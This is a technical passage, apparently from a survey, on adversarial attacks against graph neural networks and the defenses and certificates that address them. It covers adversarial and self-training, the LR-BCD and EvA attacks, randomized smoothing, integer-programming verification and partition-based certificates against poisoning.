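An attacker may leave the graph unchanged, so $L_{0/1}(f_\theta) \le L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$ for any weights, and the smallest possible clean error is therefore at most the smallest possible worst-case error. By Proposition 1, the worst-case error of $\tilde{f}_{\theta^*}$ equals the smallest possible clean error, so no GNN of the same design without a stored graph can have a lower worst-case error.

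A test doesn't measure robustness if a model can pass it by memorizing the clean graph's links, even though nobody would deploy such a model. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are new, so the model has no stored copy of their links. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that it could still restore any link between two training nodes, so their EvA attack makes only changes that involve a node under attack.

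### Self-training as the hidden cause

Real GNNs don't store the graph, but self-training has a similar effect. In the transductive setting, the first model's predictions on the clean graph include labels for the test nodes. The second model therefore trains on each test paper's words paired with the label the first model predicted before any attack, and it can learn to predict that label from the words without using links.

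Xu and colleagues had combined adversarial training with self-training, so Gosch and colleagues tested the effect of each. They trained a GCN on Cora in four ways (ordinary training, self-training, adversarial training, and the last two combined) and attacked each version. Self-training alone produced most of the robustness, and adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly. Adversarial training without self-training could make the GCN less robust than ordinary training did. They found the same pattern with other GNNs, with a smaller training budget, and on Citeseer.

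They then tested an extreme case of the flaw by training a more flexible GNN, GPRGNN, with self-training and against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contained. On Cora it was 82.0 percent accurate on the clean graph and at least 80.6 percent under each of four attacks of that size. On Citeseer the worst attack lowered its accuracy from 71.8 to 71.0 percent. When accuracy barely falls as attacks grow and stays far above what an MLP can reach from the same few labels, a tester should check whether the test nodes were present in training.

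### Three repairs

Gosch and colleagues first moved to an inductive setting by removing the validation and test nodes from the training graph. They kept 20 labeled nodes per class and left the other training nodes unlabeled. They still used self-training, but it no longer assigned guessed labels to test nodes.

They also replaced the GCN with models that learn how to weight neighbors at different distances. GPRGNN first passes each node's features through a small MLP, which gives a matrix $H$, and then computes

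$$\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H\right), \qquad K = 10.$$

The coefficient $\gamma_0$ weights a node's own features, $\gamma_1$ weights the features after one averaging step, $\gamma_2$ after two, and so on. An MLP corresponds to $\gamma = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$. In one GCN step, only $\gamma_1$ is nonzero, and APPNP, an older GNN, fixes the coefficients at PageRank weights. GPRGNN learns the coefficients, which can be negative. Adversarial training can therefore change how much GPRGNN's output depends on the links, while in a GCN it can change only how the model uses the averaged features.

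The third repair was LR-BCD, an attack with a limit at each node as well as an overall budget. It works like PR-BCD, the block-based gradient attack, but returns to the budget differently:

1. Sort the candidate changes in the block from the highest value to the lowest.
2. Accept a change if the overall budget and the local budgets at both ends have room for it. Otherwise skip it.
3. Subtract each accepted change from all three budgets, and stop when the overall budget runs out.

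Once the attack has used up a paper's local budget, it can make no other change there, however large the gradient. Finding the best set of changes under both kinds of limit is hard, and this greedy rule only approximates the solution. The approximation seems to weaken the attack very little, since LR-BCD did about as much damage as PR-BCD when Gosch and colleagues removed the local limits.

### Where the robustness comes from

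On Citeseer, with a 25 percent budget and local limits, the undefended GCN had 45.3 percent accuracy under attack and the adversarially trained GPRGNN had 70.1 percent. GPRGNN's clean accuracy was 73.7 percent, slightly above the GCN's 72.0. Gosch and colleagues ran LR-BCD directly on every model, so these attacks are adaptive. Their appendix also reports results for the intermediate steps, which show how much each step contributed to the gain. The table gives accuracy under the same attack and budget.

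| Graph | GCN | Soft Median | GPRGNN | GPRGNN, self-training | GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3 | 61.5 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| Cora | 47.9 | 62.7 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Cora ML | 48.5 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 |
| Pubmed | 52.8 | – | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 |

Switching to GPRGNN accounts for about 5 of the 24.8 points gained on Citeseer, self-training for 13 and adversarial training for 6. Adversarial training adds only 2.4 points on Cora but almost 13 on Pubmed. It helps a GCN much less, adding between 1 and 4 points to what self-training achieves alone. This supports the argument that a model needs adjustable weights to benefit from adversarial training.

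The comparison with Soft Median is less clear than it looks, because Gosch and colleagues trained Soft Median without self-training, and GPRGNN with self-training alone matches or beats it on all three graphs. However, their attack on Soft Median left its 64-neighbor limit in place. This limit hides the gradient of most candidate edges, so Soft Median's scores may be too high. In separate runs on Citeseer at the same budget, GRAND scored 59.7 percent and the adversarially trained GPRGNN scored 64.6 percent.

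These results don't include a self-trained MLP. With guessed labels, an MLP could learn from most of the papers in the graph instead of just 20 per field, so it should do much better than the usual MLP baseline. Without its score, it is unclear how much of GPRGNN's 70 percent still depends on the links.

The gains were larger when the attacker had no local limits. On Cora ML with a 25 percent budget, the GCN kept 38.0 percent accuracy, an ordinary GPRGNN 46.6 percent, and a GPRGNN trained on PR-BCD attacks 69.0 percent.

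Adversarial training also helped on heterophilous graphs. The table shows accuracy under LR-BCD on Squirrel and on a synthetic graph with two classes.

| Graph | Model | Clean | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | GCN | 42.0 | 20.1 | 15.8 |
| Squirrel | GPRGNN | 40.0 | 29.8 | 28.4 |
| Squirrel | GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 37.8 | 34.1 | 33.8 |
| Synthetic | GCN | 62.0 | 51.5 | 45.1 |
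| Synthetic | GPRGNN | 86.5 | 67.3 | 59.6 |
| Synthetic | GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 85.5 | 72.1 | 67.0 |

On Squirrel, most of the gain over the GCN comes from GPRGNN's design. Training on attacked graphs adds another 5.4 points at the largest attack budget, but this is barely more than the standard errors of the two scores, and clean accuracy falls by about two points.

The arXiv citation graph is the cleanest test of adversarial training by itself, because every training node has a true label and self-training adds nothing. Gosch and colleagues trained models on this graph with a 5 percent attack budget, and the results were weak. When the models were tested with a 10 percent budget, training on LR-BCD attacks had raised GPRGNN's accuracy under LR-BCD from 52.3 to 53.5 percent, but training on PR-BCD attacks had lowered its accuracy under PR-BCD from 50.3 to 44.4 percent. APPNP gained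 more under LR-BCD, going from 48.4 to 54.0 percent, but lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. With a 10 percent training budget, they report that an attacker needed twice as many changes to push GPRGNN below the MLP. Training on this graph is at least practical, taking about ten seconds per round and less than 20 gigabytes of memory.

### Certified accuracy

Gosch and colleagues also measured certified accuracy, the share of nodes that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee against a given number of changes. The table gives the results for Citeseer.

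| Model | No changes | 3 added edges | 5 deleted edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Soft Median | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| GPRGNN, trained on LR-BCD | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| GPRGNN, trained on PR-BCD | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

The certificate relies on randomly altered copies of the graph, each of which drops 60 percent of the links and adds 1 percent of all the missing ones. On Cora ML, this leaves an average node with about two real links and 28 false ones, which helps explain why an ordinary GCN fails even before an attack. Ignoring the links also helps a model score well. An MLP, which doesn't use them at all, would be certified on every node it classifies correctly, so its accuracy belongs in the same table.

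### What a model learns from an attacker with only a global limit

The learned coefficients suggest that GPRGNN, when trained without local limits, makes little use of the links on Citeseer, Cora, Cora ML and Pubmed, as it did on the Karate Club graph. After training on PR-BCD attacks, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ were large, $\gamma_4$ was smaller, and the odd coefficients were close to zero. Gosch and colleagues take this to mean that the model relies on each node's own features, because these return to the node after two steps, out to a neighbor and back. This interpretation is plausible for $\gamma_0$ but less certain for $\gamma_2$, because GPRGNN's averaging matrix includes self-loops, so the odd terms also carry a node's own features.

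Training also changed the kind of filter the model applied. An ordinary GPRGNN makes the values of linked nodes more alike. After PR-BCD training on the three graphs examined (Citeseer, Cora and Cora ML), the model emphasized differences between linked nodes instead. With LR-BCD training, the filter kept its general shape. The PR-BCD result makes sense because an attacker who can replace whole neighborhoods produces graphs whose links reveal little about the labels, and a model trained on those graphs does best by discounting the links.

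Robust accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. On Cora, Cora ML and Pubmed, the GPRGNN trained without local limits was about two points more accurate under LR-BCD at the 25 percent budget than the one trained with them. Gosch and colleagues say that each version is the more robust one against the attack it trained on, which is true on Citeseer but not on these three datasets. A tester who compared only robust accuracy on these three would choose the model that makes less use of the graph. On Cora's clean graph, that model scored 79.9 percent and the one trained with local limits scored 82.5 percent. On Cora ML and Pubmed, the difference in clean accuracy was less than a point.

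### Later attacks and extensions

Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA, their gradient-free search, to test adversarially trained models. The table gives GPRGNN's accuracy on Cora ML. The adversarially trained version was trained on LR-BCD attacks with a 20 percent budget, and EvA and PR-BCD had no local limits.

| Edges changed | Training | LR-BCD | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ordinary | 62.6 | 57.9 | 42.2 |
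| 10% | Adversarial | 71.3 | 66.9 | 56.6 |
| 20% | Ordinary | 55.7 | 48.7 | 34.5 |
| 20% | Adversarial | 66.7 | 57.5 | 50.0 |

EvA lowers the absolute scores considerably. At a 10 percent budget, even the adversarially trained model falls below the 60 to 65 percent that MLPs reached on Cora ML in other studies. But it still beats ordinary training by 14 to 15 points, a larger advantage than under either gradient attack, so the defense does more than exploit the weaknesses of gradient attacks. Using EvA to generate the attacks during training brought no clear further improvement, which suggests that stronger training attacks may not be the way to improve this method.

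Lee and Park object to the objective itself. They split the loss into two parts, according to whether an attack changed anything within a node's reach:

$$\lambda \times (\text{clean loss on unaffected nodes}) + (1-\lambda) \times (\text{worst-case loss on affected nodes}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of unaffected nodes. A larger training budget lowers $\lambda$, so the model learns less from intact neighborhoods and more from ones that may no longer support the label. They argue that this forces defenders to train with small budgets and leaves models exposed to larger attacks. Their alternative is the separate purifier described earlier, which did beat an adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora.

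The formula overstates the conflict, at least for GPRGNN. GPRGNN uses ten averaging steps, so with a 20 percent budget almost every node counts as affected and $\lambda$ is close to zero. Yet training on LR-BCD attacks lowered the clean accuracy of a self-trained GPRGNN by at most 1.3 points on the four small citation graphs, and on Pubmed clean accuracy rose. The formula also treats $\lambda$ as fixed, although the attacker's choice of edges determines it.

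In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) extended adversarial training to models in which every node can draw on every other node. These models use quantities such as whole-number degrees and shortest paths, which have no gradient with respect to an edge, so neither PGD nor adversarial training can run on them directly. Foth and colleagues replaced these quantities with smooth versions that give the same results on real graphs. For example, a node with a fractional degree of 3.4 gets 60 percent of the learned vector for degree 3 and 40 percent of the one for degree 4. When the resulting attacks injected new nodes into graphs of news sharing, changes to 2 percent of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. Training on the attacks improved robustness substantially, and Foth and colleagues conclude that the flexibility of these models lets them learn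 robustness better than ordinary GNNs can, much as GPRGNN gained more than the GCN.

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) reports gains in both robustness and clean accuracy for GCN, APPNP and GPRGNN, including on a heterophilous graph. A tester should check how much of the gain in clean accuracy remains when the baseline gets the same labels, whether predicted or true.

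### Why the method does not cover poisoning

As Mujkanovic and colleagues warned, adversarial training on a poisoned graph might reinforce the attack, because it searches the set $\mathcal{B}(G)$ around the poisoned graph instead of the clean one. Self-training would strengthen this effect, since the first model would learn from the poisoned graph and its mistakes would become training labels for the second.

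One might still hope that robustness to evasion carries over, because the poisoning attacker has to move first. Xu and colleagues prove a version of the standard inequality

$$\max_{\tilde{G}} \min_\theta \ell(\theta, \tilde{G}) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_{\tilde{G}} \ell(\theta, \tilde{G}),$$

so an attacker who must commit to a graph before the defender chooses the weights can't force a higher loss than one who attacks the finished model. But the inequality holds only if both sides use the same loss. In poisoning, the defender minimizes the loss on the labeled training nodes, while the attacker wants errors on other nodes. A model can fit its labels perfectly well on a poisoned graph and still misclassify many of the rest, as happened with Metattack on Cora ML.

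## Guarantees that hold against every attack within a budget

Adversarial training can make attacks harder, but it can't rule out a better attack. A certificate can, for a particular node, because it covers every graph within the budget. It therefore bounds robustness from below, while an attack bounds it from above:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any one attack}.$$

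Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly, an attack leaves 60 of them correct, and a certificate guarantees that 35 stay correct under any attack within the budget. The true robust accuracy is then between 35 and 60 percent. For each of the 25 nodes in the gap, either the attack missed a harmful change to the graph or the certificate failed to prove that none exists, so a wide gap can result from a weak attack, a loose certificate or both.

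The bounds from a certificate and an attack are comparable only if both refer to the same model. Several certificates apply only to a modified version of a GNN, so they can't be compared with attacks on the original. Many papers also report the share of nodes whose predictions are guaranteed not to change, including wrong predictions, so a model that puts every node in the same class would score 100 percent.

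### The first certificates for edge changes

To certify node $t$ against evasion, a defender needs the smallest margin that any allowed graph can produce between the predicted class $y$ and another class $c$:

$$m^*_{c}(t) = \min_{\tilde{A} \in \Phi(A)} \left( z_{t,y}(\tilde{A}) - z_{t,c}(\tilde{A}) \right).$$

Here $z$ holds the model's raw class scores and $\Phi(A)$ is the set of graphs within the budget. If the smallest margin is positive for every other class, the prediction can't change. There are too many graphs to check them all, but a positive lower bound on the smallest margin for each class is enough.

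Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, gave the first such certificate for edge changes. It works for models that compute each node's class scores from its own features and then average them with personalized PageRank weights. The edges affect only these weights, so the margin at $t$ is a weighted sum of fixed numbers. An attacker wants to steer the random walker from $t$ toward nodes that favor class $c$. If each node has its own budget and there is no overall limit, the following procedure finds the worst graph exactly:

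1. Start with any allowed set of edge changes.
2. Solve a system of linear equations to find how much the attacker gains, in the long run, when the walker is at each node.
3. At each node, choose the changes that raise this gain most, up to the node's budget.
4. Repeat until the choices stop changing.

The procedure always produces either a proof or a working attack. The worst graph is the same for every target with the same two classes, so fewer than 50 runs cover all the nodes of a graph with seven classes.

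An overall budget makes the problem NP-hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann used a lower bound on the margin instead, which still takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) tried this version on 50 nodes of Cora ML. The calculation for added edges took more than 12 hours, so they compared results only for deleted edges.

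*Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) extended certificates to the GCN, where edges also affect the hidden layers. It assumes that the attacker only inserted edges, so deleting those edges would restore the clean graph. The defender doesn't know which edges they are, so the certificate checks that no allowed set of deletions changes the prediction.

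The GCN's normalization complicates this, because deleting one edge raises the weights of the others. Zügner and Günnemann therefore derived limits on the normalized weights and searched within them. For example, if two linked nodes have three links each and can lose one each, the weight between them can rise from 1/4 to at most 1/3. The search used branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases to tighten the bounds on the worst margin. It can stop once the lower bound rises above zero or the upper bound falls below it, and about 80 percent of cases on Cora ML finished within 50 rounds. A positive lower bound proves robustness, but a negative upper bound doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the weights found may not correspond to a real graph.

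Zügner and Günnemann report that this method certified up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation. But a single edge change could still alter the predictions for up to 11 percent of nodes. Adversarial training didn't help in these tests, although the corrected version described in the previous section raised certified accuracy.

### Randomized smoothing

Both of these certificates depend on the inner workings of one kind of model. Randomized smoothing works for any GNN because it uses only the model's answers. Bojchevski and colleagues adapted it to graphs as follows:

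1. Copy the graph, deleting each edge with probability $p_-$ and adding each missing edge with probability $p_+$.
2. Classify the node on this copy, using a GNN trained on copies altered in the same way.
3. Repeat, and predict the class that wins the most votes.
4. Estimate the winner's share of the vote from a million copies, and compute a value $p$ that the true share exceeds with 99 percent confidence.
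5. Calculate the smallest share the winner could have on an attacked graph. If this is more than half, the attack can't change the prediction.

Earlier versions used one probability for both adding and deleting edges. This fails on graphs because they have so few edges compared with the number of possible ones. On Cora ML, adding even 1 percent of the missing edges leaves far more false edges than real ones. With separate probabilities, the defender can delete many edges while adding very few. In one test, Bojchevski and colleagues used $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.00002$, which adds about 79 edges to Cora ML.

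Step 5 must allow for every model that could have produced the same vote. Suppose an attacker adds $r_a$ edges and deletes $r_d$. The noise treats every other pair of nodes the same way in both graphs, so only these $r_a + r_d$ pairs matter. Group the possible copies by $q$, the number of these pairs that the noise flips in the clean graph. Each copy in a group is $\eta_q$ times as likely to come from the clean graph as from the attacked one, where

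$$\eta_q = a^{\,q-r_d}\; b^{\,q-r_a}, \qquad a = \frac{p_+}{1-p_-}, \qquad b = \frac{p_-}{1-p_+}.$$

In the worst case, the correct votes all fall on the copies that are typical of the clean graph and rare for the attacked one. The calculation therefore assigns correct votes to the groups with the largest $\eta_q$ until their total probability reaches $p$, then finds the probability of those copies under the attack.

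The answer depends only on the numbers of additions and deletions, so one calculation covers every choice of edges. The calculation needs $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups, while an earlier method could need about $n^4$ for a graph of $n$ nodes. Certifying all the test nodes of Cora ML took less than 25 minutes. The certified radius is the largest number of changes for which the guaranteed share stays above half, and it usually differs for additions and deletions.

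### Why added edges are harder to certify

The calculation is simplest when the noise only deletes edges, so that $p_+ = 0$. The guaranteed share of the vote is then

$$p_-^{\,r_a}\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{p_-^{\,r_d}}\right),$$

or zero if this is negative. The table gives the result for a node whose predicted class wins at least 99 percent of the vote, with $p_- = 0.6$.

| Changes | Guaranteed share, deletions only | Guaranteed share, additions only |
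|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 59% |
| 2 | 97% | 36% |
| 5 | 87% | 8% |
| 7 | 64% | 3% |
| 8 | 40% | 2% |

The certificate covers seven deletions but only one addition. When the attacker deletes edges, every copy of the attacked graph could also have come from the clean graph. All seven deleted edges are missing from 2.8 percent of the clean graph's copies. Even if the wrong votes, 1 percent of the total, all fall within that group, the winner still has 64 percent of the group's votes.

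An added edge is different because it survives in 40 percent of the attacked graph's copies, while the clean graph never produces a copy containing it. The vote therefore provides no evidence about the copies with the added edge, and the calculation has to count them all as wrong. At this noise level, even a unanimous vote can't certify two added edges. To certify ten, the noise would have to delete more than 93 percent of the edges.

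Results for word changes on Cora ML fit this pattern. With $p_- = 0.8$ and no added words, Bojchevski and colleagues certified a GCN against an average of 18.7 deletions but only 2.1 additions. The formula allows at most three additions at that setting.

Adding some edges at random removes this hard limit, but the votes must be nearly unanimous. At $p_+ = 0.00002$, any particular false edge appears in about 20 of a million copies. With $p_- = 0.4$, certifying a single addition requires fewer than about 17 wrong votes per million, at least in the version of the certificate that compares the winner with all other classes combined.

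The difficulty is also partly real. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that most nodes have few links, so an attacker can easily mislead the model by adding a few links to nodes of another class. None of the GNNs they tested was really robust to edge changes, though APPNP did better than the GCN and GAT.

A certificate against edge deletions can also be useful when the attacker has already added edges. If a graph may contain up to seven false edges, the clean graph is at most seven deletions away, so a certificate covering seven deletions proves that the model would give the same answer on both. Zügner and Günnemann's certificate for the GCN uses the same reasoning. A deletion certificate doesn't protect against false edges that an attacker adds after the defender certifies a clean graph.

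Smoothing has other limits. The guarantee applies to the voting model, not to the GNN inside it. Each node's certificate has up to a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so about ten of 1,000 certificates could be wrong. The guarantee covers changes to whatever graph the model receives, so EvA could reduce the number of certified nodes by altering that graph before certification.

### Collective certificates

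Certifying each node separately allows the attacker a different graph for each node, but a real global attack has to use a single graph. Suppose ten nodes lie in separate parts of a network, and misclassifying any one of them takes three changes. With a budget of three changes, node-by-node certificates cover none of the ten, even though the attacker can get only one misclassified and the other nine will always be classified correctly.

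A collective certificate bounds the number of predictions that any single perturbed graph can change. In this example, it would guarantee nine correct predictions without specifying which nine. This is useful against global attacks, but a fraud detection operator who cares about one account still needs a certificate for that node.

Smoothing treats each node separately, and Bojchevski and colleagues suggest that a better certificate could exploit the correlation between neighbors' predictions. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a collective certificate for injected nodes as well. It uses smoothing but doesn't apply to changes in existing edges or labels.

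### Exact verification by integer programming

A solver can also search for the worst graph exactly, without restricting the model to PageRank averaging. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses a trained GNN and its attacker as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each edge the attacker may change gets a 0-or-1 variable, as does each place where the network may set a negative value to zero. The solver then searches for changes that make the margin negative, and either finds an attack, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

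The solver searches faster when it is given the range of possible values for each hidden value in the network. Hojny and colleagues calculated these ranges from the attacker's budget. In their example with six nodes, one hidden value has a range of −9 to 9 if the budget is ignored. Allowing only three changes narrows the range to −4 to 9, and also accounting for edges the solver has already fixed narrows it to −1 to 4.

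They allowed both additions and deletions only when classifying whole graphs, which were tiny. The graphs average 33 nodes in ENZYMES, a set of protein graphs, and 18 in MUTAG, a set of molecules. With a limit of two hours per problem, the best solver finished 5,895 of 5,915 problems on ENZYMES and all 1,589 on MUTAG. It proved robustness in about 60 percent of cases on ENZYMES but only 44 cases on MUTAG.

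These figures come with restrictions. In the main tests, the attacker could make two changes at a node with the highest degree in the graph, one at a node with one link fewer, and none elsewhere. For each graph, the solver checked only one wrong class, although ENZYMES has six classes. Even an exact method depends on the solver's numerical precision, and Hojny and colleagues left out problems on which the solvers disagreed. Ten budgets for each of the 188 molecules would give 1,880 problems, so they seem to have dropped almost 300.

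The experiments on Cora and Citeseer allowed only edge deletions, up to ten overall and five per node. The solver therefore needed only the nodes within two steps of the target, and it finished every problem almost instantly. Adding edges could bring in any of the thousands of other nodes, which made the problem too large.

### Partition and vote against poisoning

In a poisoning attack the changes affect the weights too, so certifying a finished model isn't enough. The most successful approach for images, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, limits how many models a poisoned example can reach. For edges it works like this:

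1. Use a hash function to assign every possible edge to one of $k$ groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group of edges, with a fixed random seed.
3. Let the models vote on each node.

Adding or deleting an edge changes one group and therefore at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction survives

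$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $\tau$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 models split their votes 34, 12 and 4 among three classes. Eleven changes could move 11 votes from the first class to the second, leaving them tied at 23. The prediction therefore survives 11 changes if the original winner also wins ties, but only 10 if the runner-up does. Moving an edge counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

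The proof holds regardless of how the attacker picks the edges or how the GNN works, but the assignment in step 1 must not depend on anything the attacker can change. If it depended on a node's degree, for instance, one false edge could move many other edges into new groups and affect many models.

In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to GNNs and called it PGNNCert. One version divides the edges as above. The other splits each edge into two directed edges and keeps all of a node's outgoing edges in the same group, so an injected node can affect only one model, however many links it has.

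With 50 groups, Li and colleagues certified up to 25 changes, the maximum for any vote among 50 models. They say the second version withstands 25 changes to edges and nodes in total, but by their theorem each changed edge counts twice when classifying nodes, so the guarantee covers only 12 edge changes. On Cora ML with 60 groups, this version reached 67.5 percent accuracy without an attack and 58.8 percent certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 25.

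### Too few labels and edges to share out

More groups can give a larger guarantee, but they leave each model with less data. Gosch and colleagues report that Levine and Feizi used 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and certified half of the predictions against 392 false labels. Gosch and colleagues' main setup for Cora ML has only 843 training labels. When they divided these into 80 groups, each model got about ten labels for seven classes, and the vote was about 40 percent accurate, compared with 79 percent for a single GCN.

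The number of edges per model falls just as quickly. Dividing Cora ML's 7,981 edges into 50 groups leaves about 160 per model, so most nodes have no links. With more than about 30 groups, the vote was less accurate than an MLP.

Gosch and colleagues' method, ST-GPA, fills in the missing data separately for each model. Against false labels, it works in three steps:

1. Spread the group's few labels to nearby nodes through the graph, and keep the 50 most confident guesses per class.
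2. Train a GNN on the true and guessed labels, and add its 50 most confident predictions per class.
3. Train the final model on the enlarged set.

The order matters because a GNN trained on only ten labels would make poor guesses. The models never exchange guesses, so a false label still affects only one vote. Without an attack, accuracy recovered to about 80 percent. With 80 groups, the guarantee can cover up to 40 false labels.

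ST-GPA defends against false edges by training a GNN on each group's few edges and all the labels. It then adds synthetic edges between nodes that the GNN confidently places in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the result. This allowed 800 groups on the small graphs, enough for a guarantee against up to 400 changes, or 5 percent of Cora ML's edges. Accuracy without an attack was about 76 percent.

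Protecting labels and edges together is much harder. On the smaller graphs, only about ten groups were practical, so certified accuracy was close to zero against even one change. Pubmed has enough labels for 250 groups, and ST-GPA gave useful guarantees there.

ST-GPA needs homophily because it assumes that nearby nodes share labels, and it links nodes of the same predicted class. On synthetic graphs, it helped once at least 60 percent of edges joined nodes of the same class.

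No one knows how much the true robustness exceeds these guarantees. Gosch and colleagues tested ST-GPA on graphs that Meta-PGD had perturbed to attack a GCN, and the perturbations hardly affected it. But they acknowledge that this transfer attack wasn't adapted to the vote. An adaptive attacker would have to find which edges change the most votes across hundreds of models, and nobody had built such an attack.

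### Certificates for very wide networks

Other work certifies the training process. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, a fixed similarity function called the neural tangent kernel determines the result of training a neural network. Researchers can then replace the training run with equations and search directly for the most harmful poisoned data. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used this method to certify GNNs against poisoned node features.

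A later method, LabelCert, extended it to false labels. LabelCert's guarantee is exact for infinitely wide networks, but finite ones can behave differently. It also requires solving a mixed-integer program, which was practical only for two classes and very few labels. Gosch and colleagues compared LabelCert with ST-GPA on a two-class version of Cora ML. The table gives certified accuracy and its standard deviation.

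| Method | 5% of labels false | 10% of labels false |
|---|---|---|
| LabelCert | 68.7 ± 6.8 | 32.6 ± 2.0 |
| ST-GPA | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 36.2 ± 1.4 |

The two methods perform similarly, but the comparison uses only 20 to 40 labels, and 5 percent of them is only one or two. This tiny problem doesn't favor partitioning, and ST-GPA also runs on much larger ones.

### The MLP's free guarantee

An MLP ignores the edges, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every edge budget, whether the attacker changes edges before or after training. A certificate for a GNN is therefore useful only at budgets where the GNN's certified accuracy is higher than the MLP's accuracy.

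Experiments on the early certificates and on smoothing mostly measure the share of nodes with a guaranteed prediction. An MLP would score 100 percent on this measure, so these results can't show whether a certified GNN is the better choice. Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert's published code with 60 groups and found that its certified accuracy was below an MLP's accuracy on every graph they tried. PGNNCert declines slowly under attack, probably because its models barely use the edges.

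ST-GPA beats the MLP by a modest margin at first. The MLP reached 74.0 percent on Cora ML, 73.1 on Pubmed, 70.4 on Citeseer and 67.8 on Cora. On Citeseer, the MLP also beat a GCN trained on the whole graph, which scored 67.5 percent.

That comparison may also favor ST-GPA. With 800 groups, each model gets about ten of Cora ML's real edges. Adding one synthetic edge per original edge would give each model about 8,000 more, and the experiments allowed up to 20 times that number. Much of the gain may therefore come from the synthetic edges and the vote rather than the real graph. A tester could check this by training an MLP, adding synthetic edges based on its predictions, and training a GCN on those edges alone. That GCN would use no real edges, so it would have the MLP's unlimited guarantee. If it matched ST-GPA's accuracy, partitioning the real edges would add nothing.

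The MLP's guarantee doesn't extend to labels or features, and the other methods also assume that part of the data is clean.

| Guarantee | What the attacker may change | What must be clean |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank and GCN certificates | Edges at test time | Features, trained weights |
| Smoothing over edges | Edges at test time | Features, trained weights |
| Integer programming, as tested | Edges at test time | Features, trained weights |
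| PGNNCert | Edges, nodes, features | Labels |
| ST-GPA for edges | Edges | Labels, features |
| ST-GPA for labels | Labels | Edges, features |
| ST-GPA for both | Edges, labels | Features |
| MLP | Edges | Labels, features |

The entry for PGNNCert follows Li and colleagues' own claim, which Gosch and colleagues dispute. In node classification, every model receives the features of all the nodes. Changing the features of one labeled node could therefore affect every vote, so the guarantee against feature changes would hold only for classifying whole graphs. ST-GPA needs clean features because it hashes them to assign edges and labels to groups, so an attacker who could edit a paper's words could also move its links and label from one model to another.

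## Defenses that assume linked nodes are alike

ST-GPA and several of the filters in earlier sections need homophily. Researchers developed those filters on citation graphs, which have much more homophily than many other networks. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of payment networks, where fraudsters often deal with honest users. GNNs used for fraud detection also have an obvious attacker, so their defenses can't simply assume homophily.

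### Where the assumption enters

The similarity cut-offs in Jaccard pruning and GNNGuard assume that linked nodes are alike, as does the smoothness term in Pro-GNN. None of these rules uses the nodes' classes. They suit citation graphs because papers in the same field tend to share vocabulary and cite each other.

A different example is an online marketplace where buyers trade only with sellers. Seller $v$ has traded with three buyers. Every profile contains 18 words, and $v$'s profile shares none with those of its buyers. An attacker adds a false link from $v$ to another seller, whose profile shares six words with $v$'s. For Pro-GNN, the table repeats the simplified calculation from the section on that defense, with $\lambda = 0.2$ and four links per node.

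| Link from $v$ to | Shared words | Jaccard pruning | GNNGuard, first layer | Pro-GNN weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three buyers (true) | 0 | deleted | deleted | 0.55 |
| Another seller (false) | 6 | kept | kept | 0.70 |

Suppose an operator adds one of these filters to a classifier that has already learned that sellers link to buyers. Without the filter, three of $v$'s four links lead to buyers, so the classifier correctly labels $v$ a seller and the attack fails. Jaccard pruning leaves only the link to a seller, so the classifier labels $v$ a buyer and the attack succeeds. Pro-GNN does less harm, since it only reduces the buyers' share of the total link weight from 75 to 70 percent.

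Jaccard pruning normally runs before training as well. If all buyers and sellers differ this much, it removes every genuine trade and the classifier never learns the pattern. The classifier then works as an MLP except where the attacker has added links.

### When the harmful edge joins similar nodes

In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) proved that changing one edge of a homophilous graph raises the attack loss only if the change makes the graph more heterophilous, either by adding a link between classes or by removing one within a class. Many changes of this kind, however, do no damage.

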